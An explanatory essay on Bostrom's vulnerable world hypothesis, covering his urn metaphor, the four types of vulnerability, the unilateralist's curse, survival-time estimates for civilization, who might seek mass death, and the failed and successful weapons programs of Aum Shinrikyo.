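# The vulnerable world hypothesis and technologies that become easy to misuse

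## What does the vulnerable world hypothesis claim?

The vulnerable world hypothesis is the claim that, if technology keeps advancing, civilization will at some point gain abilities that make its devastation almost certain, unless it has become far better at policing individuals and settling conflicts between states. The philosopher Nick Bostrom named the idea and defined it precisely in *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (2019). The best-known case is a weapon so destructive and so easy to make that one person or a small group could cause a catastrophe. The definition also covers accidents, wars that states have strong reasons to start, and slow harms to which billions of people each add a little.

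Bostrom pictures invention as drawing balls from a giant urn. Each ball is a possible idea, discovery or technology. White balls are beneficial, and gray ones do moderate harm or mix good with bad. A black ball is a technology that by default destroys the civilization that invents it. Balls can't be put back, because people have no way to un-invent things. Humanity has drawn many balls, most of them white, and they have helped its population grow about a thousandfold in ten thousand years and raised incomes and lifespans over the last two centuries. It has drawn no black ball so far, which Bostrom credits to luck because he sees no sign that anyone's technology policy has been especially careful.

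Inventions from elsewhere have destroyed civilizations. European ships and weapons were something like a black ball for the indigenous peoples of the Americas and Australia. Examples of civilizations destroying themselves are harder to find, apart from local cases such as Easter Island, where on one account the inhabitants cut down their forests and their society then collapsed. Bostrom also uses "technology" very broadly, so a scientific idea, an institutional design or an ideology could in principle be a black ball. In his urn metaphor, the color of every ball is at first a complete surprise, but he later relaxes this assumption.

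### Easy nukes

In September 1933 the physicist Leo Szilard read that Ernest Rutherford had dismissed the idea of useful energy from nuclear reactions as "moonshine". Annoyed, he went for a walk and thought of the nuclear chain reaction on the way. Later work showed that a bomb needs several kilograms of plutonium or highly enriched uranium, which are very hard to produce. Bostrom asks what would have happened if physics had been different and anyone could have set off a nuclear explosion with some glass, a metal object and a battery.

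Szilard first considers secrecy. Few other physicists will agree not to publish unless he tells them why, and telling them spreads the secret. Physics also keeps advancing, and before long any inventive science student can work out the method.

Suppose Szilard and Albert Einstein convince President Roosevelt to ban nuclear physics outside secure government laboratories. The government cannot explain the ban without revealing the secret. Universities close their physics departments, and the expelled physicists try to guess the reason. Some guess correctly, and a few of them tell colleagues to impress them. Someone who thinks the ban is wrong publishes the method in protest. Laboratory staff let details slip, spies carry the secret abroad, and foreign scientists, who are not subject to the ban, discover it themselves. As the number of people who could publish the method grows, it becomes closer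 to certain that one of them will.

Confiscating the materials is the last resort. A government could not confiscate all metal, because civilization can hardly do without it. It could halt glass production and seize windowpanes, but broken glass would remain scattered across the landscape for years, and some people would hide batteries and magnets before the police arrived. Bostrom expects that the political will for such measures would emerge only after a few cities had been destroyed.

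In the outcome Bostrom calls optimistic, nihilists, extortionists and people who are merely curious destroy many cities. The survivors live without glass or electricity, under close surveillance, and the authorities may execute on the spot anyone they find with forbidden materials. In the pessimistic outcome, order breaks down and factions fight civil wars with nuclear weapons until nobody is left who can build a bomb from scrap. Even then, the knowledge survives or can be rediscovered, and the danger returns as soon as people can again make glass and generate electricity.

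In reality, nine states have nuclear weapons and, as far as anyone knows, no non-state group has ever had them. The thought experiment highlights that nuclear controls have always depended on the difficulty of building a bomb, a fact of physics that nobody chose or knew in advance. It is not evidence about which technologies are still in the urn.

### The definition, part by part

Informally, the hypothesis is that the urn contains at least one black ball. Bostrom's exact version is that if technology keeps developing, people will "at some point" gain a set of capabilities that make civilization's devastation "extremely likely", unless the world has by then moved far enough out of the "semi-anarchic default condition".

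The semi-anarchic default condition is his term for how the world is now, and it has three features:

- Limited preventive policing. States cannot reliably detect and stop a forbidden act before someone carries it out, even when more than 99% of the population strongly opposes the act.
- Limited global governance. The world has no dependable way to solve coordination problems between states, least of all where they see vital security interests at stake.
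- Diverse motives. Many actors want money, power, status or comfort. A few would destroy civilization even if it cost them dearly, and Bostrom calls these the apocalyptic residual.

Scholars of international relations use "anarchy" to describe a world with no government above states. Bostrom uses the term more broadly, for a condition that comes in degrees and also exists within states. Well-run states try hard to prevent murder, for example, but murders still happen. Societies survive these failures because a murderer can usually kill only a few people.

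Under the hypothesis, an event counts as devastation if it is at least as bad as the death of 15% of the world's population, or as a fall of more than 50% in world GDP that lasts over a decade. Fifteen percent of today's population is about 1.2 billion people. As a share of humanity, that is more than double the combined death toll of both world wars and the Spanish flu. An economic decline that large and long would also be unprecedented. The Great Depression cut world output by an estimated 15% or less, and most of the loss was recovered within a few years.

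Bostrom sketches a version of the hypothesis that sets the threshold at human extinction, but he chose a lower one because he wants to know when the harm of carrying on as now would outweigh reasonable objections to drastic political change. A person could prefer a world government to a nuclear holocaust without expecting the holocaust to cause extinction. The lower threshold makes the hypothesis easier to satisfy than talk of a civilization-destroying ball suggests, since a world that lost 15% of its people might well recover. The definition also gives no number for "extremely likely" and no date for "at some point", so a few more safe decades would do little to refute the hypothesis.

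A vulnerability can begin and end. In the easy nukes scenario, it begins when someone discovers the method. It ends if defenses become good enough, at a reasonable price, to keep nuclear explosions from doing unacceptable damage, or if technology regresses so far that nobody can make the bombs. Regress might not be enough if many finished bombs remained. If no defense is possible and technology doesn't regress, the world stays vulnerable permanently.

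A stabilized world still contains the dangerous technology, but it has changed the semi-anarchic default condition enough to keep the technology from leading to catastrophe. So the hypothesis does not imply that civilization is doomed. Possible responses are to stop technological development, change the range of human motives, build up policing, or build up global governance. Bostrom thinks the first two hold limited promise, which leaves policing and global governance. One policing scheme he describes would have everyone wear a monitoring device.

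### Four types of vulnerability

Bostrom sorts vulnerabilities by what causes the damage. In a **Type-1** vulnerability, a technology is so destructive and so easy to use that the apocalyptic residual makes devastation extremely likely. The main example is the easy nukes scenario, in which civilization falls because hundreds of people, with no need to coordinate, each destroy a city.

The more destructive a technology is, the harder it can be to use and still create a civilizational vulnerability. If five semi-skilled people could build a bomb of a few kilotons in a year, most cities would probably survive, and Bostrom doubts that this would amount to such a vulnerability. If the same five people could spend the year making a pathogen that kills billions from a single release, it would, because only one group anywhere has to succeed. He expects that civilization would then probably not last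 more than a few years. The risk depends on the overlap between the apocalyptic residual and the empowered actors, meaning the people who have the skill, materials and access to use the technology, and an overlap of one person is enough if the technology is sufficiently destructive.

A **Type-2a** vulnerability exists when a few powerful actors, usually states, are able to devastate civilization and have incentives to do so. The example is "safe first strike", an altered Cold War. By the mid-1960s each superpower could absorb a nuclear attack and still hit back, in large part because its enemy could not find its missile submarines, and this made striking first much less attractive. In the altered version, submarines are easy to track, one nuclear explosion can wreck other warheads over a much wider area, and nobody can detect a missile launch in time to respond. The side that struck first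 would survive fairly well, or believe it would, and the other side would be destroyed. Mutual fear could then be enough to start the war. Part of this scenario may be less hypothetical than it sounds. Bostrom quotes a former commander of the US Pacific Fleet who recalled a period when the Americans knew exactly where the Soviet submarines were, in port or at sea.

In a **Type-2b** vulnerability, a great many people each have an incentive to do something slightly harmful, and the combined harm is devastating, though none of them could do serious damage alone. Bostrom's example is "worse global warming". If the climate were several times more sensitive to greenhouse gases, the world might face a rise of 15 or 20°C instead of the roughly 3°C that forecasts now suggest, while people would have the same everyday reasons to drive and burn fuel. He concedes that the example is strained. Carbon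 dioxide was about ten times more abundant in the Cambrian period than now, so complex life might never have evolved on a planet that sensitive. An industrial chemical with a strong and delayed warming effect would be a more plausible cause.

Types 2a and 2b both arise from motives that ordinary people and governments have. Car emissions, for example, would be no problem if only one driver in a million chose to drive. A Type-1 danger comes instead from how many people are able to do something destructive, even though almost nobody wants to.

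In a **Type-0** vulnerability, a technology carries a hidden risk, and responsible people who go ahead with it in good faith devastate civilization by accident. This requires neither malice nor bad incentives. In Bostrom's "surprising strangelets" example, a high-energy physics experiment starts a process that converts ordinary matter into exotic "strange matter" and consumes the planet. Physicists have analyzed this possibility and found the chance negligible. Bostrom thinks that if such a disaster did happen, it is far more likely that the analysis was mistaken than that it was correct and the unlikely event occurred anyway.

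### The burning atmosphere and Castle Bravo

Bostrom draws on a real case from 1942, when Edward Teller, a physicist on the Manhattan Project, the American atomic bomb program, wondered whether a nuclear explosion might be hot enough to start a self-sustaining reaction in the air or the oceans. J. Robert Oppenheimer, who led the Los Alamos laboratory, ordered calculations, which indicated that this would not happen. The first nuclear test, Trinity, confirmed this in 1945. Even so, a later write-up, which Bostrom quotes, called further work on the question "highly desirable". *Why the future doesn't need us*, by the computer scientist Bill Joy (2000), gives the risk after a revised calculation as three in a million, and adds that Oppenheimer was worried enough about the test to arrange for a possible evacuation of part of New Mexico.

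On March 1, 1954, the United States tested a new type of hydrogen bomb, Castle Bravo, at Bikini in the Pacific. Bostrom puts the predicted yield at 6 megatons, with a range of 4 to 8. Los Alamos National Laboratory's *66 years ago* gives 6 to 7, and Brookings' *Castle Bravo* gives 5 to 6. All three put the actual yield at 15 megatons. The fuel contained two isotopes of lithium, and the designers had assumed that only lithium-6 would add to the reaction, but lithium-7 added even more. Fallout spread over 7,000 square miles, according to Los Alamos, and irradiated islanders, American servicemen and the crew of a Japanese fishing boat.

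American weapons scientists had therefore got one such calculation right and another badly wrong, and Bostrom considers it lucky that the one they got right was about igniting the atmosphere. He imagines a scenario called "Castle Bravissimo", in which a nuclear explosion could ignite the atmosphere, this was as easy to overlook as the behavior of lithium-7, and life on Earth ended in 1945.

That looks like a Type-0 disaster, since nobody wanted it and a hidden fact of nature caused it. Rivalry could make it Type-2a, in which powerful actors have an incentive to impose a risk of destruction on the whole world. Suppose the physicists had found a 1% chance of ignition and had known that another ten years of study would settle the matter. The leaders of the Manhattan Project would presumably have wanted to wait, but they might have tested the bomb anyway for fear that Hitler would not wait. That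 fear could have been misplaced. According to Albert Speer, the German armaments minister, Werner Heisenberg had discussed a runaway chain reaction with Hitler, and this may have reduced Hitler's interest in a bomb.

To distinguish Type-0 from the other types, Bostrom counts a case as Type-0 only if the key actors would have gone ahead even with adequate coordination among them, because they believed that the benefits outweighed the costs. The historical Manhattan Project is hard to classify. Its physicists did the calculation and believed the answer, but they were working in the middle of a war and in what they believed was a race. Bostrom admits that even the strangelets example doesn't fit perfectly, because contests for national prestige help to pay for particle accelerators.

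The distinction matters in practice because more careful calculation helps prevent an honest mistake but does little to stop a race in which the competitors already know the odds and go ahead regardless. Bostrom's present-day example of such a race is the development of machine superintelligence, where a leading developer might have to choose between launching its system before it is safe and losing its lead to somebody more reckless.

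### What Bostrom leaves open

Bostrom regards the truth of the hypothesis as an open question, though he thinks it would be unreasonable, on the available evidence, to be "at all confident" that it is false. This is a fairly weak claim, which someone could accept whether they gave the hypothesis even odds or were nearly certain it was true. Bostrom does not say how probable he thinks the hypothesis is. This leaves a gap in the practical argument, because he also says that the hypothesis supports surveillance and global governance roughly in proportion to its probability.

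Bostrom argues that stronger policing and stronger global governance would protect against a wide range of vulnerabilities. He counts this as a considerable reason in their favor, but says other reasons might outweigh it, and he gives no overall verdict on surveillance or world government. He notes that surveillance could help despots put down rebellion and could make everyone else timid and conventional, and that a world government captured by a bad ideology might never permit the experiments that would show people a better way. He spends little space on such objections because he considers them already well known.

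Bostrom writes that any general capacity to cope with inventions that put mass destruction within everyone's reach would require real-time surveillance of the whole world. Targeted measures, such as background checks for staff in certain biology laboratories, can guard against particular dangers, and he suggests that anyone who wants to act should begin with them. But he doubts that they would cover a danger nobody had foreseen. Critics have often read him as simply calling for mass surveillance. A commenter on Maxwell Tabarrok's *Enlightenment Values in a Vulnerable World* (2022) objects to that reading but goes too far the other way, saying that Bostrom thinks mass surveillance necessary only against a biological weapon with which one malicious person could kill billions.

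### Forerunners

The worry dates back to the first atomic bombs. On November 28, 1945, less than four months after Hiroshima, the philosopher Bertrand Russell told the House of Lords that atomic bombs were certain to become cheaper and much more destructive, and that a bomb of the existing kind might one day set off a far larger explosion by fusing hydrogen. He then asked whether a scientific society could continue to exist, or "must such a society inevitably bring itself to destruction?" (Hansard, the official record of the British Parliament, 1945).

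Russell was thinking of states, and he saw no use in paper prohibitions because a country that seriously expected war would lose more by obeying one than by breaking it. He wanted to abolish war through an international body that had sole control of atomic energy and was strong enough to fight a great power. Otherwise, he thought, the only people left would be a few in remote places who were too unscientific to build the weapons. Bostrom's pessimistic version of easy nukes ends in nearly the same way. The EA Forum's encyclopedia entry *Vulnerable world hypothesis* calls the speech "arguably" an early expression of the idea. It also cites the philosopher Toby Ord's point that early discussions of such risks were about nuclear war because no other known technology seemed capable of a catastrophe on that scale. The next speaker in the debate, Viscount Maugham, came closer to the general problem.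 He said it seemed to him impossible to take measures against all possible future inventions, and he turned to the one at hand.

Joy, then chief scientist of the computer company Sun Microsystems, brought the lone attacker into the discussion. He argued that nuclear weapons had required rare materials and closely guarded information, and that chemical and biological weapons had tended to need large programs. Genetic engineering, nanotechnology and robotics would need neither large facilities nor rare materials, so knowledge alone would put mass destruction within reach of individuals and small groups. He called this "knowledge-enabled mass destruction". He thought self-replication made the danger worse, because a bomb goes off once while an engineered organism can copy itself. He also thought the breakthrough to molecular assemblers, machines that build things atom by atom, would quite likely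 come within twenty years, but it had not come by the end of 2020.

In *A planet on the brink of oblivion*, the astronomer Martin Rees (2003) described a world with "millions of independent fingers on the button of a doomsday machine", where one person's irrationality or error could kill everyone. In a book published the same year, he put the odds that present civilization would survive the century at "no better than fifty-fifty" (quoted in *End of the world?*, Issues in Science and Technology).

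Rees suspected that a world in which millions of people could each trigger doomsday might be too unstable ever to come about, like a very high house of cards. Long before technology became that destructive, millions of people would be able to cause harm on the scale of the worst terrorist attacks of his day, and a society that could not prevent repeated attacks might decay first. The easy nukes story has no such gradual build-up, because Bostrom's Szilard discovers the whole danger on a single walk.

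## How can a danger that almost nobody wants become almost certain?

A very small chance becomes a large one when enough people have it. Suppose that N empowered actors could each carry out an attack, and that each has a probability p of doing so in a given year. One actor refrains with probability 1 − p. If the actors decide independently, all of them refrain with probability (1 − p)^N, so the chance that at least one attacks is

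1 − (1 − p)^N

If a million actors each have a one-in-a-million chance of attacking in a given year, the chance of at least one attack that year is about 63%. It is below 100% because one attacker a year is an average, and some years have none while others have two or three. When each actor's chance p is small, the result depends almost entirely on Np, the expected number of attackers per year. Doubling the number of years raises the chance of an attack as much as doubling the number of actors.

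| Expected attackers per year (Np) | Chance of at least one in a year | In ten years | In a century |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.001 | 0.1% | 1% | 9.5% |
| 0.01 | 1% | 9.5% | 63% |
| 0.1 | 9.5% | 63% | over 99.99% |
| 1 | 63% | over 99.99% | over 99.99% |

The easy nukes scenario requires hundreds of attackers. Bostrom thinks their existence "almost follows from the law of large numbers" if any randomly chosen person has some small chance of wanting to attack. He finds it plausible that more than one person in a million would want to, and that no threat of punishment would deter them. One in a million is about 8,000 people worldwide. If everyone decided independently, the actual number would rarely differ from 8,000 by more than 200, so hundreds of attacks would be almost certain. The one-in-a-million figure is Bostrom's judgment, and it would take evidence to establish how many people have such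 motives.

### Shared causes and shared ignorance

Independence means that one actor's decision to attack doesn't make another's more or less likely. Bostrom expects this to stop being true after the first attack, because the destruction of a city would give other people the idea. Copycats don't change the chance of a first attack, but they raise the number that follow. Those extra attacks matter if each bomb destroys one city, but they hardly matter if a single release of a pathogen is enough to cause the catastrophe.

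A bigger problem is that nobody knows p, and an error in it applies to every actor at once. Suppose there are ten million actors, and p is equally likely to be one in a million or one in a billion. Putting the average, about one in two million, into the formula gives a 99% chance of an attack. The correct answer is about 50%, because an attack is nearly certain if p is high and has a 1% chance if p is low. So using a single best guess for p tends to overstate the chance of disaster. An unknown technical obstacle has the same effect, since whatever defeats one attacker may defeat them all. Copies of a single AI agent would be an extreme case, because they would tend to make the same choice.

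### People who mean well

The formula applies equally to mistakes and malice. *The Unilateralist's Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity* (Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg, 2016) considers a group in which any member can do something that affects everyone, such as publishing a dangerous discovery. All of them want what is best for everyone, and each acts if they estimate that the benefit is above zero. When the action is harmful, a larger group is more likely to include someone who overestimates its benefit enough to act. The paper calls this the unilateralist's curse. It resembles the "winner's curse" in auctions, where the highest bidder has probably overestimated what the item is worth.

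In one numerical example, the true value of an action is −1, and each person's estimate of it has a random error with a standard deviation of 1. Each person has a 16% chance of wrongly concluding that the action is good. The chance that at least one person goes ahead is 29% with two people, about 50% with four, and 82% with ten. If the ten acted on the average of their estimates, they would go wrong less than once in a thousand times. Misjudgment is also far more common than a wish to kill millions, so a disaster caused by misjudgment becomes likely when only a handful of people are able to act, while one caused by malice becomes likely only when a great many are.

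The clearest historical case is the introduction of rabbits to Australia. Many people could have brought wild rabbits there, but in 1859 one landowner, Thomas Austin, imported a dozen or two from England for sport, and their descendants destroyed large areas of farmland. Another case is closer to Szilard's problem in the easy nukes story. Until the late 1970s, probably only four governments knew how a hydrogen bomb works, and all four kept it secret. Then staff at *The Progressive*, an American magazine, pieced the mechanism together and published it because they believed that nuclear secrecy was fueling the Cold War. If the weapon had been easy to build, a single well-meant article could have raised the number of people able to build one from dozens to millions, and at least one of them would almost certainly have wanted to use it.

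People can avoid the unilateralist's curse by voting, by deferring to an institution or by requiring a higher estimate of an action's value before they take it. In a version of the model where actions are as likely to be good as bad, each of two people should act only if their estimate is above 0.54, and each of four only if it is above 1. *Rational Unilateralists Aren't So Cursed*, a reply on the forum LessWrong, stresses that the curse affects only agents who ignore the fact that others could have acted and chose not to.

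Real people seem to make part of this correction. *It Only Takes One* (Lewis, Allen and colleagues, 2024) reports eight experiments with 1,518 participants, including elected policymakers, doctors, AI researchers and judges. Participants usually acted too often, going ahead when the action looked only slightly better than the alternative. But they also disliked being solely responsible for a bad outcome, so they acted less often when few people could act and they knew the stakes were high. A few scientists who know they hold a dangerous secret may therefore be more careful than the simple model predicts. This reluctance would help less in a large, scattered group that doesn't recognize the danger.

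*The Unilateralist's "Curse" Is Mostly Good* argues that acting alone has generally done more good than harm, and quotes a concession by Bostrom and colleagues that history does not clearly favor conformity. Bostrom and colleagues give the counterexample of Daniel Ellsberg, who leaked the Pentagon Papers about the Vietnam War when most of his colleagues with the same access presumably thought it wrong. They reply that people may remember mavericks' successes better than their failures, and that past scholars may have been so deferential that a push toward acting alone did them good. The objection is a good argument against a general rule of conformity, but it has less force where one mistake could be irreversible and very large, since a good average record doesn't make up for that.

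### How destructive, and how easy

Even when an attack is almost certain, civilizational devastation may not be, because it also depends on how many successful attacks it would take. The rough numbers below show why Bostrom judges the five-person bomb and the five-person pathogen so differently, and how both compare with a third case, very easy nukes. The death tolls per bomb are assumptions added for illustration, and the threshold for devastation is about 1.2 billion deaths.

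In the "very easy nukes" scenario, a Type-1 vulnerability, anyone can make a portable thermonuclear bomb at the kitchen sink in an afternoon. If each bomb killed a million people, 1,200 bombs would reach the threshold for civilizational devastation. If one person in a million chose to attack, there would be 8,000 attackers.

**Moderately easy nukes.** Suppose a team of five can build one small bomb in a year, and each bomb kills 50,000 people. Reaching the threshold of 1.2 billion deaths would take 24,000 bombs and 120,000 person-years of secret work. If ten teams succeeded every year, there would be a nuclear attack almost every year, but the death toll after a decade would be 5 million, far below the threshold.

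In the **moderately easy bio-doom** scenario, the team spends the year on a pathogen instead, and one success is enough to cause devastation. If a team succeeded every two years on average, the chance of devastation within five years would be about 92%.

Only the second case falls short of devastation, although its attackers need exactly as much skill and time as those in the third. Even the second case might qualify, because devastation can also be economic. A world that lost ten city centers a year might abandon its other cities, so far fewer than 24,000 bombs could be enough.

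### Would fewer attackers mean less risk?

Bostrom thinks that halving the apocalyptic residual would more plausibly reduce the risk from Type-1 vulnerabilities by 5% or 10% than by half, because nobody knows how destructive the next such technology would be. If it lets an average person kill at least a million people, he considers it roughly equally likely that the person could kill one million, ten million, a hundred million, a billion or everyone. On his estimate, the number of attackers needed to devastate civilization could therefore fall anywhere across several powers of ten, each about equally likely.

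The 5% and 10% follow from a short calculation. Call the number of people who would attack R, and the number it takes M. Suppose that the logarithm of M is equally likely to fall anywhere in a range k powers of ten wide. Devastation happens if M is no larger than R. Halving R therefore helps only with technologies for which M lies between R/2 and R. That is a slice of log₁₀(2), or about 0.301, out of a range of width k, so the probability of devastation falls by 0.301/k:

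- 10 percentage points if the range covers three powers of ten
- 7.5 points if it covers four, as Bostrom's list from a million deaths to everyone roughly does
- 5 points if it covers six

A fall of 7.5 percentage points cuts the risk of devastation by 7.5% only if devastation was nearly certain beforehand, as it is in Bostrom's definition of a Type-1 vulnerability. If the chance had been 50%, the same fall would cut the risk by 15%.

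Bostrom presents the even spread over powers of ten as a reasonable starting point but gives no evidence that real technologies follow it. Technologies that let one person kill a million may be much more common than those that let one person kill a billion. In that case, most dangerous technologies would need many attackers, and reducing the number of attackers could lower the risk much more than it would under an even spread. For example, if every value of M from 1 to R were equally likely, halving R would halve the risk.

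The error could also go the other way. With 8,000 potential attackers, halving the number might achieve nothing, because the remaining 4,000 could still kill 4 billion people if each killed a million. The estimate of 5% to 10% assumes that the residual is small enough for some technologies to be out of its reach.

The calculation also ignores time. It treats R as a fixed group who all attack, whereas attackers would actually appear over the years. If one successful attack is enough and attackers appear once a decade on average, halving their number cuts the risk in any one year from 9.5% to 4.9% and doubles the expected wait from 10 years to 20. The delay is valuable if a vaccine or another defense is being developed. Bostrom accepts a version of this point for the period just after a discovery, when perhaps only specialists in a certain kind of laboratory can use it. Screening applicants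 to those laboratories could then make a real difference for several years.

### How long would civilization last?

John Sotos, a physician and retired US Air Force colonel, turned the same arithmetic into an estimate of how long civilization has left. He published his model in *Biotechnology and the lifetime of technical civilizations* (2019) and worked through more examples in *On the Unimportance of Superintelligence* (2021). It has two inputs: N, the number of independent actors able to end civilization, and P, the chance that any one of them does so in a given year. Civilization survives t years with probability (1 − P)^(Nt). Setting this to one half and solving for t gives the median survival time:

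t = ln(0.5) / (N × ln(1 − P)), or approximately 0.69 / (NP)

| Who could end civilization | Annual chance for each | Median survival |
|---|---|---|
| 3,000 molecular biologists | 1 in a million | 231 years |
| 30,000 molecular biologists | 1 in a million | 23 years |
| 180,000 researchers in genetics | 1 in a million | 3.8 years |
| 2,755 billionaires (people or families) | 1 in a million | 251 years |
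| The same billionaires, but one has a 15% chance | 1 in a million for the rest | 4.2 years |

If there are ten times as many actors, or each is ten times as likely to cause a catastrophe, the median survival time falls to a tenth. The last row shows that a single very dangerous actor can add more risk than thousands of ordinary ones, so the average value of P is little help in finding where the risk comes from.

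Sotos uses this model to argue that a hostile superintelligence, an AI far more capable than people in almost every field, would add little to the danger. If it were no more likely to end civilization than a single biologist, adding it to a world with 3,000 biologists would shorten civilization's median lifespan by 28 days. But he also considers a superintelligence with a 5% chance per year of ending civilization, which he equates to 50,000 biologists. That would cut the median from 231 years to about 13. His conclusion that superintelligence is a secondary concern therefore depends on his belief that tens of thousands of people can already end civilization, or soon will be able to.

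Sotos also offers the model as a solution to the Fermi paradox, the puzzle of why we see no sign of alien civilizations. *Bioterrorism and the Fermi Paradox* (2013) had already proposed that every species able to build rockets soon destroys itself when some individual designs a pathogen that kills everyone. In Sotos's model, only one civilization in 10^24 would remain after 80 times the median survival time. That figure is simply one half multiplied by itself 80 times, and it holds only if N and P stay constant throughout.

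They probably wouldn't stay constant even for a few decades. If N started at 3,000 and grew by 10% a year, the median would fall from 231 years to about 33. If better defenses instead reduced the annual risk by 10% each year, the total risk over all future time would be only about 3%. So a small yearly chance becomes a near-certainty only if it doesn't shrink fast enough. The vulnerable world hypothesis allows for this in principle, because a vulnerability ends once defenses are good enough, but Sotos's formula has no term for defenses.

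Sotos's values for N and P are also weak. The 180,000 researchers he counts for N each published at least five articles indexed under "genetic techniques" between 2008 and 2015. He assumes for the sake of argument that anyone with such knowledge could make or copy a civilization-ending plague, but a publication record is little evidence of that ability. He also calls one in a million "probably too low" for P. If both values had been right in 2015, civilization would have had about a one-in-seven chance of surviving until now.

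Righetti's *Dual-Use AI Capabilities and the Risk of Bioterrorism* (2025), written for the research organization GovAI, uses the same basic method for a more recent estimate, with separate figures for different groups and for each step of an attack. Drawing on case studies, interviews and forecasting surveys, he estimated that about 89,000 people could engineer a virus capable of causing an epidemic, and that the chance of a lone attacker starting such an epidemic is about 0.15% a year, with a 90% range from 0.02% to 1.4%. If AI systems coached people through the laboratory work and the planning, he estimated that the number of capable people would rise to about 981,000 and the annual chance to about 1%, with a range from 0.15% to 13%.

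The number of capable people therefore rises elevenfold, but the risk rises only sevenfold. Most of the newcomers don't have a doctorate in laboratory biology, and Righetti thinks such people are less likely to try. This corrects the simple formula, which treats every added actor as equally dangerous.

Righetti's first estimate works out to roughly one epidemic a year for every 60 million capable people. Sotos assumed one event a year for every million, and his event, the collapse of civilization, is much worse. With 89,000 capable people, Sotos's formula gives a median of about eight years until that collapse, while Righetti's figures give about 460 years until a lone attacker causes an epidemic. Righetti's central estimate is that such an epidemic would kill 2.5 million people, far short of civilizational devastation. The two men use nearly the same arithmetic, and most of the gap in years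 comes from their assumptions about how many capable people would try and how often they would succeed.

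## How many people would try to cause mass death?

Bostrom cites no study for his claim that more than one person in a million belongs to the apocalyptic residual. He relies on the general argument that human character varies so much that some fraction of people would choose even the most reckless or immoral act.

That argument makes it likely that the residual contains somebody, but gives little indication of its size. If one person in a billion belonged to it, we would expect about eight such people worldwide, and the chance of there being none would be 0.03%. If the share were one in ten billion, the chance of there being none would be 45%. In *Existential Terrorism*, Kallenborn and Ackerman (2023) also appeal to the law of large numbers and conclude that "at least a handful" of people almost certainly want to exterminate humanity. Bostrom's share implies 8,000 people. The difference matters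 because a handful might be enough with a sufficiently deadly pathogen, but not with easy nukes.

### Destroying a city and destroying the world

Bostrom is partly counting different people from Kallenborn and Ackerman. Each of Bostrom's 8,000 would destroy a city, which a person might do for revenge or extortion without wanting civilization to end. Presumably far fewer people want everyone dead.

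In *Agential Risks* (2016), the philosopher Emile Torres asks who would press a "doomsday button" if everyone on Earth could reach one. Anyone who deliberately caused human extinction would have to be both suicidal and "omnicidal", meaning they wanted everyone else to die. Torres argues that this rules out most states and political terrorists. Al-Qaeda, for example, wants to change humanity rather than end it, and a suicide bomber usually dies so that a group can survive. Someone who wanted only to cripple civilization permanently would not need both traits.

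Torres then classifies the agents who might cause such a catastrophe on purpose. They include superintelligent AI, ecoterrorists, apocalyptic religious believers and "idiosyncratic actors", people with private grievances or delusions. Torres suspects that this last group is the largest. One example is the two students who killed 13 people at Columbine High School in 1999. Their propane bombs failed, but could have killed all 488 students in the cafeteria. Torres thinks they would have pressed a doomsday button if they had had one. This is a guess, since people who hate their school may not hate humanity. Robert Blitzer, a former FBI counterterrorism official, similarly told Congress in 1998 that many of the Americans behind chemical and biological incidents were unstable loners pursuing personal vendettas, according to the Center for Nonproliferation Studies' *Toxic Terror* (2016).

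Groups with such aims should be rarer than individuals, because their members need a shared reason. Kallenborn and Ackerman find three ideologies that could supply one:

- Cathartic utopianism, the belief that a corrupt world must be destroyed so that a better one can replace it. Most believers wait for outside forces to do this, and only those who think they must act themselves are dangerous.
- Extreme environmentalism, which holds that humanity or its civilization must go so that other species can flourish.
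- Strong negative utilitarianism, the view that reducing suffering matters above all else, which could make ending all human life look like a kindness. Kallenborn and Ackerman know of no violent group that has adopted it.

Some groups of this kind would fail Torres's test for extinction but still meet the hypothesis's threshold of killing 15% of the world's population. For example, RISE, a radical environmental group, wanted to kill everyone except a small band of its own members, who would then repopulate the Earth.

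Torres returned to the subject in *Maniacs, Misanthropes, and Omnicidal Terrorists* (2023). There, Torres also asks who would be most responsible if a global catastrophe had happened, a question that goes with Luke Kemp's concept of "Agents of Doom". The answer could be someone who never wanted a catastrophe, as in Bostrom's Type-2a and Type-0 vulnerabilities. Torres recommends using this approach together with the earlier one.

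### Aum Shinrikyo

The Japanese cult Aum Shinrikyo ran the most extensive biological weapons program of any non-state group yet discovered, according to Bleek's *Revisiting Aum Shinrikyo*. Much of what is known about the program comes from *Aum Shinrikyo* (2011), for which Danzig, Sageman and colleagues interviewed former members, including some on death row. They did further interviews for the second edition, which also appeared in Japanese as *オウム真理教* (2012).

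Aum began in 1984 as a yoga studio in Tokyo. Its founder, Shoko Asahara, first taught that spiritual practice could prevent an apocalypse, then that only his followers would survive it, and finally that they should hasten it. In 1990 Aum ran 25 candidates for parliament and spent about $7 million on the campaign. Asahara won 1,783 of about 500,000 votes, and the defeat strengthened his view that ordinary people were not worth saving.

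The biological program started soon afterwards. Danzig and colleagues estimate that members brewed about 450 metric tons of liquid that they hoped contained botulinum toxin. They sprayed it from trucks near two American naval bases, Narita airport, the parliament and other targets, but nobody seems to have fallen ill. One member slipped into a tank of the liquid and nearly drowned, but showed no symptoms. In 1993 the group sprayed anthrax bacteria from a building in a residential neighborhood, but it had only a vaccine strain. Neighbors complained about the smell. Bleek writes that Asahara eventually decided American warnings about bioterrorism were a trick to make groups like his waste their efforts.

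The chemical program did kill people. In June 1994, members released the nerve agent sarin in Matsumoto to attack judges hearing a case against the cult, killing eight people and injuring 200. On March 20, 1995, they released it on the Tokyo subway and killed 13. The official count of more than 6,000 injured consists mainly of people who sought compensation, and Danzig and colleagues think a few hundred were seriously hurt. Aum also built a plant designed to make 70 tons of sarin but never got production going there.

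Aum had enough money for its weapons programs but too few suitable people. *Chemical/Biological Terrorism* puts its assets at more than $1 billion, and Bleek says it was willing to spend millions on the programs. By 1995 it had about 10,000 members in Japan, but it gave the important work to roughly a dozen trusted insiders to keep the programs secret. A virologist with little practical experience of bacteria ran the biological program, and his high rank in the cult protected him when the program failed. At the launch of the 2011 report, Danzig said trained chemists can follow a recipe, whereas growing bacteria takes "a hands-on feel" (Global Security Newswire's *Cult Demonstrates Chemical Terrorism Threat*, 2011).

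Danzig and colleagues found no sign that fear of punishment weakened the commitment of Aum's leaders to these weapons, so the leaders fit Bostrom's description of people whom nobody can deter. Police attention still disrupted their work. In January 1995 a newspaper reported traces of sarin near one of Aum's compounds, and the cult destroyed its stocks. When it learned in March that a police raid was coming, it hurriedly made a weak batch and used it on the subway. The purer sarin it had destroyed would probably have killed many more people.

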